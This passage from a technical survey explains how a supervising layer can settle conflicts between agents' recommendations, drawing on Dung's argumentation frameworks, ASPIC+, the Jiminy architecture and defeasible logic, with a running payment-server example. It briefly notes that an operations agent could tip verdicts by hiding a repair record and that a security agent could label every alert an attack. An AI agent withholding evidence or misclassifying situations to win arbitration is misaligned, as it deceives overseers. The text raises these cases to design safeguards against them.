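Some such drawback is hard to avoid. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) includes an example from economics in which one option beats another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. By that standard, an option with scores of 2, 2 and 2 beats one with scores of 1, 1 and 1, but an option with scores of 3, 0 and 0 is not comparable with either. Treating the third option as tied with both makes the ranking complete but not transitive, because the first two do not tie with each other. Leaving it unranked keeps the ranking transitive but incomplete.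 For a supervising layer, an incomplete ordering is usually better, because a person can see which pair to decide, whereas a cycle goes unnoticed until all three rules apply at once.

### Priorities that agents can argue about

So far, the priorities have come from outside the dispute. In Prakken and Sartor's *Argument-based extended logic programming with defeasible priorities* (1997), the parties reach them by argument, as they do any other conclusion. One rule can rank newer rules above older ones, another can rank board policy above department policy, and either can have exceptions. An argument about which rule ranks higher can then support or undermine an argument about what to do.

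Prakken and Sartor describe the test for accepting an argument as a game between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent puts forward an argument, the two sides take turns replying, and the argument is justified if the proponent can always leave the opponent without a reply. The opponent only has to produce a conflicting argument, without showing that it has priority, but the proponent has to overcome that argument, if necessary by arguing that the priorities favor the proponent.

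Suppose A rests on a board policy and B on a newer rule of the operations department. The proponent defends A, and the opponent replies with B. The proponent answers that A's rule takes priority because the board outranks the department, and the opponent answers that B's rule takes priority because it is newer. The proponent then cites a company charter that puts rank before date, and the opponent has no reply to that. If the opponent had raised C against A instead, the proponent would have answered with D. A is therefore justified, and the layer isolates the server. Without the charter, the dispute about priorities would stay unresolved, and A would not be justified.

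Modgil later brought this idea into Dung's framework. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009) allows arguments for preferring one argument to another. In the server example, an argument that security outranks service would cancel B's attack on A without attacking B itself.

The main advantage is a record of the reasons for each priority, which lets a person who disagrees challenge a particular step. The method also handles exceptions that no one could list in advance. However, arguments about priorities have to end somewhere, and they ended here only because no one disputed the charter. Brewka tested a program with two rules that each gave priority to the other, and the program derived nothing. A company therefore still needs a few top-level priorities that the agents cannot contest, or a person who decides when the priorities do not settle a conflict.

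### Jiminy and the smart home

The Jiminy architecture, named after the cricket who is Pinocchio's conscience, combines many of these ideas in a system for several parties with different moral views. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) presents the original version, using the example of a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where the drug is illegal. The home must choose between doing nothing, alerting the parents, and alerting both the parents and the police. Its norms come from three stakeholders: the family, the manufacturer and the law.

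The family's norms support telling the parents and not calling the police. The manufacturer's norms forbid reporting customers unless the law requires it. The law's norms support calling the police. The teenager argues that smoking for medical reasons is legal, which would undercut the legal argument, but the home has observed that the smoking is recreational. Two preferred extensions remain, and both contain this observation. One also contains the argument for calling the police, and the other contains the family's and the manufacturer's arguments against it.

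To choose between the cases for and against calling the police, Liao and colleagues attach values to the arguments and rank the values from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. The case for calling promotes legality and health, while the case against promotes every value except legality. Liao and colleagues consider two ways for the home to compare these sets of values.

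The democratic principle counts one set as at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. Because the ranking here is complete, this means comparing the highest value in each set. Legality ranks above everything on the other side, so the home calls the police. The elitist principle counts one set as at least as good as another if the other set contains a value that none of the first set's values rank below. Here, this means comparing the lowest value in each set. Health is the lowest value on both sides, so the sets tie and the home still can't decide.

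The comparison is sensitive to details that seem unimportant. If the family left health out of its argument, its lowest value would be doing good to consumers, which ranks above health, and the elitist principle would then favor not calling the police. Oddly, leaving out a worthy value would help the family. Under the democratic principle, adding a value can help instead. If the manufacturer could attach legality to its argument, perhaps by noting that the law also protects privacy, the sets would tie. A company that ranks values should therefore decide in advance which values each kind of argument may claim.

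### The three steps of the later Jiminy

The journal version, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drops the comparison of values and treats ranking as a last resort. If the stakeholders' separate recommendations conflict, the system tries three steps in order:

1. It pools the stakeholders' arguments and works out which attack which.
2. It merges their norms, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
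3. It applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the given circumstances.

The example is now a smart speaker whose manufacturer is registered in Norway. The speaker records its users and picks up signs of a grave danger to the public. Legal norms require the device to comply with the law, and companies doing business in Norway to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The users want the speaker to protect their privacy but also to report grave dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when there is such a danger. Under the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

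Pooling the arguments leaves two preferred extensions. One supports collecting the data and reporting the danger, and the other supports protecting privacy. Legal compliance appears in neither because the example encodes the argument for collecting data as attacking the one for complying with the law, but not the reverse. Pooling reduced the disagreement partly by eliminating the law's recommendation, which few people would consider a moral agreement.

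Merging the norms makes matters worse, increasing the number of preferred extensions from two to three. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR together produce an argument for following the GDPR that neither stakeholder could have made alone. In a variant, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy. Permissions override obligations in their system, so the merged norms then support a single position, which is to comply with the law and report the danger.

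In the original case, the system then ranks the stakeholders. Its rules place the law above the manufacturer whenever a device collects user data. They place the law above the users if there is a grave danger, and the users above the law if there is not. The speaker therefore complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the danger, but it neither protects privacy nor collects data without permission. The norm to report the danger came from the users, and the argument for it succeeds because the ranking eliminates their privacy argument, which had attacked it.

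In the payment server example, the pooling step leads to the same stalemate between A and B. Merging could resolve it if, for example, the operations department's rules classified any server with a standby as replaceable and the security department's rules permitted taking replaceable servers offline at peak hour. Otherwise, the layer would need a ranking rule, such as "after an alert from a working sensor, security outranks operations."

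Liao and colleagues suggest that a system with little time, such as a self-driving car, could work through the steps until its deadline and act on the best recommendation so far. In sensitive cases, the stakeholders could agree to stop at the first step that resolves the conflict, which avoids ranking anyone unless necessary. The speaker example shows that stopping early is risky, because a step can remove a conflict by dropping a legitimate concern.

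### Who sets the ordering, and whether it should be fixed

None of these methods determines who should write the priorities. In 2019, Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to supply rankings of values when they approve a product, with users free to set their own in less critical systems. They also warned that a stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's could have an unfair advantage. The 2023 version takes the ranking rules as given.

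In *Towards Multipolicy Argumentation*, Bassiliades, Spanoudakis and Kakas (2018) have an arbitrator rank the stakeholders according to the law or the administrator's preferences. Software then turns each preference between two stakeholders into preferences between the actions they might recommend. With five possible actions, a single preference becomes 20 rules that no one has to write by hand. The stakeholders can also keep their own policies private. However, the ranking cannot easily give security priority over operations on isolating servers but not on restarting them. An expert can edit the generated rules to add such distinctions.

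In one example, an energy manager normally outranks the people who use a building, so saving energy takes priority over comfort. The order reverses when the user is the IT manager and the room houses servers. A fixed ranking would get one of these cases wrong. Liao and colleagues reject any general ranking of stakeholders, comparing them to sovereign countries, none of which ranks above the others. That comparison is weaker inside a company, where every department answers to a board that can rank them.

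A fixed ranking, however, gives predictable verdicts that auditors can check easily, and it leaves the agents nothing to argue about. A ranking that depends on context creates disputes about what the context is. If security outranks operations during an attack, the security agent has a reason to classify every alert as an attack. The 2023 Jiminy addresses part of this problem by settling the ranking from the facts, the stakeholders' definitions and the ranking rules before any priorities take effect. A stakeholder whose description of the situation has lost to another's therefore cannot defend it using the rank it would have provided, but this does not help if no one disputes the description.

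For a single company, the best arrangement is probably a fixed default with a short list of exceptions, written by someone who is accountable for the outcome and does not own any of the agents. The conditions for each exception should be checked against records that the agents who benefit do not control. For example, operations might outrank security at peak hour unless a working sensor has raised an alert. The layer should then check the maintenance log itself to see whether the sensor works, instead of relying on the operations agent to report the repair.

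## Dung-style argumentation with priorities

Once the company has written a priority ordering, the layer needs a procedure to combine it with the graph of attacks. Several procedures extend Dung's framework to do this, and they differ mainly in how they treat an attack on a higher-ranked argument. One common treatment can make the layer isolate a server because of a sensor's alert, even though the layer has also accepted that the sensor is faulty.

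### The definitions

In Dung's theory, an argumentation framework specifies only which arguments there are and which of them attack which. Dung defines everything else from these two components. The table applies his definitions to the four arguments and four attacks of the server example.

| Kind of set | Condition | Server example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free | No member attacks a member | Eight sets, including {B, C} |
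| Admissible | Conflict-free, and defends all its members | {}, {B}, {D}, {A, D}, {B, D} |
| Complete extension | Admissible, and contains every argument it defends | {D}, {A, D}, {B, D} |
| Grounded extension | The smallest complete extension | {D} |
| Preferred extension | An admissible set that no larger admissible set contains | {A, D}, {B, D} |
| Stable extension | Conflict-free, and attacks every argument outside it | {A, D}, {B, D} |

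The set {B, C} is conflict-free but not admissible, because D attacks C and neither B nor C attacks D. The set {B} is admissible, since B attacks its only attacker. It is not complete, because D has no attackers, so every set defends D and a complete extension must contain it. Every finite framework has at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension at all, as Caminada notes in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*.

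### Computing the grounded extension by hand

Dung's characteristic function, F, takes a set of arguments S and returns every argument that S defends:

F(S) = {x : S attacks every attacker of x}

The grounded extension is the smallest set that F returns unchanged. In a finite framework, one can find it by applying F to the empty set, then to the result, and so on until nothing changes. For the server example, this takes two steps:

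1. F({}) = {D}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers, and D is the only one.
2. F({D}) = {D}. D attacks C, but A has a second attacker, B, which D does not attack. Nor does D attack A, the attacker of B.

The method never has to take an argument back, because a larger set defends everything that a smaller set inside it defends.

Labels give the same result and are easier to use on paper. An argument is labelled "in" once all its attackers are "out", and "out" once at least one attacker is "in". When no more labels follow, the remaining arguments are undecided. Here D is in, C is out, and A and B are undecided. The labels also show that C is rejected while A and B are not, which the extension {D} does not show.

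An undecided argument can still block others. Suppose a maintenance agent recommends an update that requires a restart, and B attacks it because restarting would interrupt service. B is neither accepted nor out, so the update is undecided too. One unresolved dispute can therefore hold up recommendations from agents that have no part in it. Researchers in the field nickname arguments like B "zombie arguments" (Prakken, 2025, in the course reader *Computational Argumentation*).

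### Cycles, and when the methods agree

A and B form an even cycle, a ring of an even number of arguments in which each attacks the next. An even cycle on its own has two preferred extensions, each consisting of alternate arguments in the ring, and both are stable. Its grounded extension is empty.

An odd cycle has no such solution. The three rules in the last section form one, since X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If the layer accepts X, it has to reject Y. Z then has no surviving attacker, so the layer has to accept Z, which defeats X. Starting with Y or Z leads to the same contradiction. This is why the only preferred extension was empty and there is no stable extension. An argument that attacks itself is an odd cycle of length one.

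Stable extensions are risky for a supervising layer because a single odd cycle can leave the whole graph without one. Dung illustrates this with a marriage problem in which two of five people love each other and the other three form a love triangle, each loving the next. The only preferred extension contains the couple's marriage and leaves the other three unmarried. No stable extension exists, so stable semantics gives no answer even about the couple. An odd cycle about backup schedules could likewise leave the layer without a verdict on the payment server. Dung argues that a missing stable extension does not mean the framework contains an error, since the situation it describes may have no stable solution.

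An attack from outside can break a cycle. If an accepted argument defeats X, then Y has no undefeated attacker and the layer accepts it, which defeats Z. More information about one of the arguments may therefore be enough to settle all three.

Dung proved several conditions under which the methods agree. In a finite graph without cycles, the grounded and preferred extensions coincide, as they did in ArgRE's main experiment, and the same set is the only stable extension. If a graph has cycles but no odd ones, every preferred extension is stable, although there may be several. A stronger condition is that no argument both indirectly attacks and indirectly defends the same argument, for example through one path of attacks with an odd number of steps and another with an even number. The grounded extension then contains exactly the arguments that all the preferred extensions share. The server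 example meets this condition, so its grounded extension contains only D, the one argument that {A, D} and {B, D} share.

### Adding a priority

The simplest way to add priorities is to ignore any attack whose target ranks strictly higher than the attacker. In the preference-based frameworks that Amgoud and Cayrol introduced in 1998, the remaining attacks count as defeats. The layer then applies Dung's definitions to the defeats instead of the attacks.

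If security outranks operations, B's attack on A fails, and the other three attacks still hold. The computation now takes a step more:

1. F({}) = {D}, as before.
2. F({D}) = {A, D}, because C is now the only argument that defeats A, and D defeats C.
3. F({A, D}) = {A, D}, so the computation stops.

The layer isolates the server. No cycles remain, so the preferred and stable methods give the same verdict.

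The ranking produces this result only because of D. Before engineers repaired the sensor, the grounded extension was {B, C}, the same as when the operations agent withholds D. The server therefore stayed up, even though security outranked operations. This seems right, because a recommendation whose reasons have failed should not win just by having a high rank.

### How a deleted attack causes a contradiction

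Now suppose the company ranks all three departments, with security first, diagnostics second and operations third. If the layer applies this ranking to every attack, C's attack on A also fails. Before the repair, only A's attack on B remains, and the grounded extension is {A, C}. The layer isolates the server because of the alert while also accepting that the alert is no reason to isolate it.

Adding D does not help. D comes from the operations agent, which ranks below diagnostics, so D's attack on C fails as well. The extension becomes {A, C, D}, in which D contradicts C and C contradicts A.

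The cause is that an attack has two roles. Modgil and Prakken (2018) point out in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that it marks two arguments as incompatible and also lets one serve as an objection to the other. A priority can reasonably decide whether the objection succeeds, but it cannot make the arguments compatible. Deleting the attack removes both the objection and the record that the arguments are incompatible.

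One response is to use the original attacks to check for conflicts and the defeats only to decide what a set defends. The layer would then reject {A, C}. But in a purely abstract graph, this breaks Dung's method of building up the grounded extension. Before the repair, nothing defeats A or C, so the first step adds both and produces a set that the definition forbids. Modgil and Prakken prove that this problem cannot arise in their system if the rules and the ordering meet certain conditions, which are covered later in the discussion of consistency.

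### Exempting, reversing or ranking extensions

Three other remedies change how the priorities work. The table compares them with simple deletion, using the full ranking of security, diagnostics and operations.

| Method | Before the repair (no D) | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every attack on a higher-ranked argument | {A, C}: isolated, with a contradiction | {A, C, D}: isolated, with contradictions |
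| Delete such attacks, except undercuts | {B, C}: stays up | {A, D}: isolated |
| Reverse such attacks | {A}: isolated | {A, D}: isolated |
| Keep all attacks and rank the preferred extensions | {B, C}: stays up | {A, D}: isolated |

Modgil and Prakken exempt undercuts from the priorities. An undercut already expresses a preference for not drawing the conclusion, so they think a ranking that overruled it would contradict that preference. In an example they take from the philosopher John Pollock, an object looks red but a red light is shining on it. The light is a reason not to trust the object's appearance, but it isn't evidence that the object is some other color. It makes little sense to ask whether the rule "things that look red are red" outranks that reason.

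The exemption gives low-ranked agents considerable power, because a single undercut from any of them can eliminate a recommendation from the top department. As a safeguard, agents can still attack the undercut's premises, and priorities can apply to those attacks. The security agent cannot dismiss C on the basis of departmental rank, but it can dispute the fault report, and the layer can then compare the reliability of the two sources.

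Amgoud and Vesic propose reversing the failed attack, so that if C attacks A and A ranks higher, A defeats C. Modgil and Prakken discuss and reject their proposals. Reversal always removes one of the two conflicting arguments, but before the repair it removes the wrong one. The layer rejects a correct report of a faulty sensor because the security department outranks the diagnostics department, although rank has no bearing on whether the sensor works.

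Reversal works better than deletion for a different kind of conflict. In an example from Amgoud and Vesic, an expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and is therefore expensive, and a three-year-old child says that it is not a Stradivarius. The child's claim attacks the expert's argument, but the expert's conclusion that the violin is expensive does not attack the child's claim. Because the expert ranks higher, deletion leaves both arguments accepted, while reversal correctly leaves only the expert's.

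Modgil and Prakken reply that the example omits the expert's first step, that the violin is a Stradivarius, which is an argument in its own right. This argument defeats the child's claim, so even simple deletion gives the right answer. The reply is convincing for the violin, but it doesn't solve the server problem, where "the sensor works" is not a step in A. It also assumes that the graph contains every argument that the available reasons support. Modgil and Prakken accept that imperfect reasoners will not always get perfect results. Agents often submit only their final recommendations, so a layer that relies on this reply needs software to add the intermediate steps as separate arguments.

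The last remedy keeps every attack, computes the preferred extensions and uses the ranking only to choose one of them. The accepted set is then always conflict-free. Before the repair, {B, C} is the only preferred extension, so there is no choice to make. After the repair, the ranking selects {A, D} over {B, D}. However, rank can never override a one-way attack. If the violin graph leaves out the expert's first step, the only extension contains the child's claim, and the expert's rank has no effect. Amgoud and Vesic have also proposed using priorities to compare whole sets of arguments. Modgil and Prakken object that it is unclear how this would work in a dialogue, where people use preferences to answer one objection at a time.

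Exempting undercuts is probably the best default for a supervising layer that can tell them from other attacks. If the layer has only an unlabelled graph, ranking the extensions is safer than deleting attacks. Deletion can lead the layer to accept a contradiction, while the worst outcome of ranking is that the ranking is ignored.

### Ranking values

Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks rank the values that arguments promote, such as safety or fairness, instead of the arguments themselves. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) sets out a version in which each argument has one value. An audience is a ranking of the values from highest to lowest. An attack succeeds for an audience unless the target's value ranks above the attacker's, so attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed.

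The advantage is that the framework can explain why people who accept the same arguments and attacks still reach different conclusions. In an example about banning diesel cars, the argument for a ban promotes environmental responsibility, while one objection, that tradespeople cannot afford new vehicles, promotes social fairness. One expert ranks economic viability first, followed by infrastructure, fairness and the environment, so the objection succeeds. Another also ranks economic viability first but places the environment above fairness, so the objection fails.

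Lisowski and colleagues add a third expert, who ranks fairness first, then the environment, economic viability and infrastructure. They combine the three rankings into a joint view with the Borda rule, which gives a value one point for each value below it in each ranking. Economic viability gets 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2, so the objection succeeds for the group. The experts could instead vote directly on which attacks succeed. But Lisowski and colleagues prove that methods meeting several natural requirements can combine the experts' graphs into one that no single ranking of values would justify. A layer that must explain its verdicts should therefore combine the rankings first.

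Values also remove many cycles. An attack succeeds only if the target's value does not rank above the attacker's. If every attack in a cycle succeeded, the values could only stay level or fall from one argument to the next, and since the cycle returns to its starting point, they would all have to be the same. Any cycle with at least two different values therefore contains an attack that fails, which breaks the cycle. If every cycle in a graph has at least two different values, each audience gets a single extension, and the preferred and grounded methods agree.

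However, value-based frameworks can have the same deleted-attack problem. If A promotes security, C promotes accuracy and the company ranks security higher, C's attack on A fails and the layer can again accept both. A simple precaution is to give all factual arguments, such as C and D, the value of truth, which every audience must rank first. The ranking of security and service then applies only to disputes about what to do.

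### Arguments with internal structure

ASPIC+, the system that Modgil and Prakken use, represents the steps within each argument. An argument starts from premises, which are either certain or open to dispute, and applies strict or defeasible rules to reach a conclusion. Each step is a sub-argument. In this form, argument A might have two steps, one from the alert to the conclusion that there is an intruder, and one from there to the conclusion that the server should be isolated.

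ASPIC+ adds undermining to rebutting and undercutting. Undermining attacks a disputable premise, such as the claim that an alert fired. An undercut now targets a particular rule, which for C is the rule that an alert means an intruder. Nothing can attack the conclusion of a strict rule directly, because anyone who rejects it must reject something earlier in the argument. An attack on a sub-argument also applies to every argument built on it.

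This structure determines which arguments a priority should compare. Suppose a network agent finds that the login behind the alert came from a staff laptop, and concludes that there is no intruder. The company ranks the three relevant rules from weakest to strongest:

1. An alert means there is an intruder.
2. A login from a staff laptop means there is no intruder.
3. If there is an intruder, isolate the server.

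If each argument takes the rank of its final rule, the network agent's argument outranks the argument that there is an intruder, but not the longer argument for isolation. A preference-based framework that treats each argument as a single unit therefore deletes the attack on the argument for isolation. As a result, the layer isolates the server because of an intruder, even though it has accepted that there is no intruder. ASPIC+ records that the attack targets the first step and compares the network agent's argument with that step alone, so the step fails and so does the argument for isolation. Prakken, who gives an abstract version of this example, concludes that labelling each attack as subject to priorities or exempt from them would not be enough, because the framework must also specify which part of the argument is under attack.

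### Last link and weakest link

Because an ASPIC+ argument can contain many rules, ASPIC+ needs a way to turn a ranking of rules into a ranking of arguments. Modgil and Prakken define two principles for this. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules in each argument, or the disputable premises if neither argument has any defeasible rules. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and all the disputable premises. If both arguments contain disputable premises and at least one contains a defeasible rule, an argument ranks lower under this principle only if both its rules and its premises are weaker.

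When either principle has to compare sets of several rules, it can use the elitist or the democratic comparison from the smart home example. If the ranking is complete, the elitist comparison again judges the sets by their lowest-ranked rules, and the democratic comparison by their highest-ranked rules.

Prakken compares the last-link and weakest-link principles with an example about a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehavior, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but it may not deny access to professors. The rule that snoring is misbehavior ranks lowest, the rule protecting professors comes next, and the rule denying access ranks highest. Under last link, the professor has to leave because the rule denying access outranks the rule protecting professors. Under weakest link, the argument for denying access is only as strong as the rule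 about snoring. The premise that the person snores also ranks below the premise that the person is a professor, so the professor can stay.

Some scholars prefer last link here because the conflict is between the two rules about access, and the rule about snoring only determines whether one of them applies. But a second example with the same structure suggests that weakest link is better. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish and therefore probably likes whisky, but the same person loves fitness and therefore probably dislikes whisky. Uncertainty about whether the person is Scottish should weaken the prediction that they like whisky, as weakest link implies. Prakken suggests that last link may suit reasoning about norms and weakest link reasoning about facts.

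Recommendations usually combine the two. Suppose the alert and the peak hour are both certain, and the company ranks the rule for isolating servers with intruders above the rule for keeping servers up at peak hour. It ranks both above the rule that an alert means an intruder. Under last link, A outranks B and the layer isolates the server. Under weakest link, A takes the rank of its weak first step, so B outranks A and the server stays up. TOAST, an online tool for ASPIC+, lets users choose between the principles, and in this case that setting alone would determine what happens to the server.

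It seems better for the layer to use weakest link to decide whether there is an intruder, and then last link to decide what company policy requires if there is. A weak alert would have to survive the evidence against it, but it would not lower the rank of the security policy. Once the first step accepts that there is an intruder, the second step still ignores how likely that is. If the company wants to isolate servers only when an intrusion is very likely, it should write that threshold into the rule. ASPIC+ allows this combination because it leaves the ordering of arguments open, but the designer would have to check that the combined ordering still gives consistent results.

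### Choosing a cautious or a permissive method

The grounded extension is cautious because it accepts nothing that depends on an unresolved conflict. A permissive method chooses one preferred extension and acts on it. Prakken thinks the choice between these approaches depends on the purpose. A judge deciding whether a suspect is guilty should be cautious, while a software agent with two conflicting goals may do better to achieve one of them than neither.

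Being cautious about which arguments to accept leaves some verdicts undecided, and the indecision can spread, as with the software update that B blocked. Undecided verdicts also favor B, as delay does, so a cautious method can still lead to risky outcomes.

A permissive method leads to arbitrary choices. Without a ranking, {A, D} and {B, D} are equally good, so a random choice would isolate the server in about half of identical cases. If the software takes the first extension it finds, the decision may depend on the order in which it stores the arguments, and an auditor would find no better reason for it. The number of choices also grows quickly, since ten separate two-way conflicts produce 1,024 preferred extensions. The layer must adopt one extension as a whole. A and B each belong to some preferred extension, so a layer that accepted every argument found in any of them would try to isolate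 the server and keep it in service.

A compromise is to act on whatever all the preferred extensions support, even if they support it for different reasons. Prakken's example is a man who was born in Holland but has a Norwegian name. The arguments that he is Dutch and that he is Norwegian conflict, but either way he probably likes ice skating. The grounded extension doesn't support this conclusion, because each argument for it depends on an unresolved claim. The payment server needs an engineer either way, to restore payments by another route if it is isolated or to watch for an intruder if it stays in service. The layer can therefore call an engineer before it has settled the dispute. Prakken warns that such a conclusion is justified in a different sense from one that rests on an accepted argument. The decision to call an engineer would lose its support if both A and B turned out to be wrong.

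Grounded verdicts are also easy to explain. Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, describes a game between a proponent and an opponent, similar to Prakken and Sartor's. The proponent loses if either side has to repeat an argument, or if both sides use the same one. An argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can always win. If security outranks operations and undercuts are exempt, the proponent puts forward A, the opponent raises C, and the proponent answers with D. The opponent then has to concede D, withdraw C and concede A. If A and B are unranked, the opponent can also raise B, and the proponent loses because the only answer is to repeat A. An engineer could play the opponent to find out why the layer isolated the server, or which unresolved objection stopped it. If the proponent plays well, the game has at most twice as many moves as there are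 arguments, so the explanation stays reasonably short.

For most supervising layers, the grounded extension is better for settling facts and for deciding on actions that are hard to reverse. If it leaves a recommendation undecided, the layer can present the preferred extensions to a person as the consistent options. A permissive choice makes sense when any option would be acceptable and waiting would be worse, such as when two agents recommend different, equally good backup servers.

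### The objection that graphs discard content

Critics can fairly object that Dung's graphs leave out what matters most, because he ignored the content of arguments. The graph of the server example does not show that A is about security, that C is about a sensor or that D is more recent than the fault report. Two disputes with the same graph get the same verdict, even if one is about a faulty sensor and the other is about a patient's treatment. As Modgil and Prakken point out, Dung's theory also gives no guidance on how to define arguments and attacks. It therefore provides no way to check whether someone has drawn the graph badly.

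The usual reply is that the content is used in building the graph, where it determines which arguments there are and which attack which. After that, which arguments survive depends only on the attacks, so the same short computation works for sensors and medicine alike. Dung supported this claim by showing that several existing systems of defeasible reasoning, and some solutions in game theory, are special cases of his framework.

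This reply is good for a graph of defeats, but much weaker for a graph of attacks to which the layer must still apply priorities. In both the faulty sensor and staff laptop examples, the same ranking can be right for one kind of attack and wrong for another. Modgil and Prakken therefore recommend working out the defeats before computing extensions, while the structure of the arguments is still available.

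A full ASPIC+ model requires someone to write the agents' reasons as formal rules, which may be too much work when language models send recommendations in free text. A layer can still avoid the errors described here if it also records each attack's type (rebuttal, undercut or attack on a premise), the step of the argument it targets, and the priority the layer applied to it.

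## Defeasible logic

Instead of drawing a graph of attacks, a supervising layer can work directly from the rules behind the recommendations. Donald Nute devised defeasible logic for this kind of reasoning, and Guido Governatori, Michael Maher and others developed it into a family of related logics. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe a version with five ingredients:

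- Facts are statements that no one disputes, such as "Tweety is an emu."
- Strict rules include "emus are birds."
- Defeasible rules include "birds typically fly."
- Defeaters can block a conclusion but never establish one. "A heavy animal might not be able to fly" stops the layer from concluding that a heavy bird flies, without showing that it doesn't.
- A superiority relation gives the priority between rules whose conclusions contradict each other. It must not contain cycles.

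### The procedure for a conclusion

Anything that follows from the facts and strict rules alone is certain. To establish any other conclusion, the layer takes four steps:

1. Check that the facts and strict rules do not prove the opposite.
2. Find an applicable rule for the conclusion, meaning a strict or defeasible rule whose premises the layer has already established.
3. List the rules for the opposite conclusion, including defeaters, and discard any with a premise that the layer has shown to be unprovable.
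4. For each opposing rule that remains, find an applicable rule for the original conclusion that outranks it.

If all four steps succeed, the conclusion q holds, which logicians write as +∂q. They write −∂q when the layer has shown that the procedure cannot establish q. This is weaker than proving the opposite of q, because the layer may be unable to establish either side. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the rule set.

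The server example needs five defeasible rules:

- r0: if an alert fired, the sensor is reliable.
- r1: if an alert fired and the sensor is reliable, isolate the server.
- r2: if it is peak hour, do not isolate the server.
- r3: if there is a fault report, the sensor is not reliable.
- r4: if there is a repair record, the sensor is reliable.

The first rule states argument A's implicit presumption that sensors normally work. r3 outranks r0 because a report about this sensor is better evidence than a general presumption. r4 outranks r3 because the repair came after the report, and r1 outranks r2 because the company decided to put security before service. The facts are the alert, the peak hour, the fault report and the repair record.

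The layer first has to determine whether the sensor is reliable. r4 applies, and the only rule against it is r3, which r4 outranks, so the sensor is reliable. Both premises of r1 now hold. The only rule against isolation is r2, which r1 outranks, so the layer isolates the server.

Without the repair record, r4 no longer applies. r0 still supports the sensor's reliability, but r3 outranks r0, so the layer concludes that the sensor is not reliable. It therefore discards r1, which leaves r2 unopposed, and the verdict is "do not isolate." The operations agent could produce this verdict by hiding the record, although *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri et al., 2013) proves that working out which rules to reveal is computationally hard in general.

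The preference-based methods reached the same verdicts when undercuts were exempt from priorities, but defeasible logic needs no exemption. Its priorities are local, meaning they apply only between rules with opposite conclusions. r1 is about isolation and r3 is about the sensor, so the layer never compares them, and the security department's rank cannot protect its recommendation from a fault report. The company could still reintroduce the problem by ranking r0 above r3 because r0 belongs to the security department. The layer would then conclude from an alert that the sensor behind it works, whatever the diagnostics agent had found.

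r3 also goes slightly further than argument C did. C gave a reason not to rely on the alert, whereas r3 concludes that the sensor is unreliable. Rewriting r3 as a defeater would be closer to the original. The verdict on the server would stay the same, but the layer would no longer assert that the sensor is broken, which matters if another rule orders a replacement for every unreliable sensor.

Suppose the only support for the sensor's reliability were two circular rules: the sensor is reliable if its alerts are genuine, and its alerts are genuine if the sensor is reliable. The basic logic cannot prove that the sensor is reliable, but because it does not detect the loop, it also cannot show that this is unprovable. The layer could then neither apply r1 nor discard it, so it would reach no verdict about the server.

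### Ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation

Suppose there is no repair record and the company never ranked r3 against r0. The layer can then prove neither that the sensor is reliable nor that it is unreliable. Logicians call such a statement ambiguous, and defeasible logics differ in how they handle ambiguity.

The procedure above blocks ambiguity. Since the layer cannot prove that the sensor is reliable, it discards r1, and r2 prevails by default. The verdict is a firm "do not isolate," even though the sensor's reliability is still unresolved.

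Other versions propagate ambiguity, so doubt about whether the sensor is reliable leads to doubt about whether to isolate the server. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (Maher, 2012) explains this using support, a notion weaker than proof. A statement has support if some rule for it has supported premises and no opposing rule with proven premises outranks that rule. The layer may discard an opposing rule only if one of its premises lacks support. In the server example, r0 supports the claim that the sensor is reliable, so r1 still counts against r2. Since r2 does not outrank r1, the layer cannot conclude "do not isolate." It cannot conclude "isolate" either, because applying r1 requires proof that the sensor is reliable, which the layer does not have.

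| Evidence and ranking | Is the sensor reliable? | Blocking | Propagating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair record present | Yes | Isolate | Isolate |
| No repair record, r3 above r0 | No | Do not isolate | Do not isolate |
| No repair record, r3 and r0 unranked | Open | Do not isolate | No verdict |

The two versions differ here only when an earlier dispute remains unresolved. Propagation then has much the same effect as the "zombie arguments" in Dung's framework, which are not accepted but can still prevent other arguments from being accepted.

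*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) discusses a criminal case with the same structure. Two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict over whether the defendant was responsible, and the law presumes innocence unless the prosecution proves responsibility. A blocking logic yields a verdict of not guilty. A propagating logic yields no conclusion about guilt, because the evidence of responsibility has not been refuted. Governatori and Maher argue that propagation is the better model of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because it allows a conclusion only when no unrefuted evidence supports the other side.

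For a supervising layer, blocking is suitable when a wrong default would do little harm, or when waiting would do more harm than an occasional mistake. If two agents disagree about whether a disk is nearly full, the layer can reasonably let the nightly backup go ahead. Propagation is better when treating an open question as closed would be dangerous and a person is available to look into it. The payment server is such a case, because the alert may be genuine. The server stays up in the meantime under either version, but only propagation gives the layer a reason to call someone.

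A single rule set can also use both ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation. In Governatori and Maher's example, a defendant found innocent is entitled to compensation, and the default is no compensation. Under blocking alone, the defendant receives compensation while their innocence is still in doubt. Under propagation alone, no conclusion about compensation can be reached. Governatori and Maher therefore label individual premises with the standard of proof each requires. The compensation rule requires innocence to be proved under propagation, but compensation itself is decided under blocking, so the defendant gets nothing.

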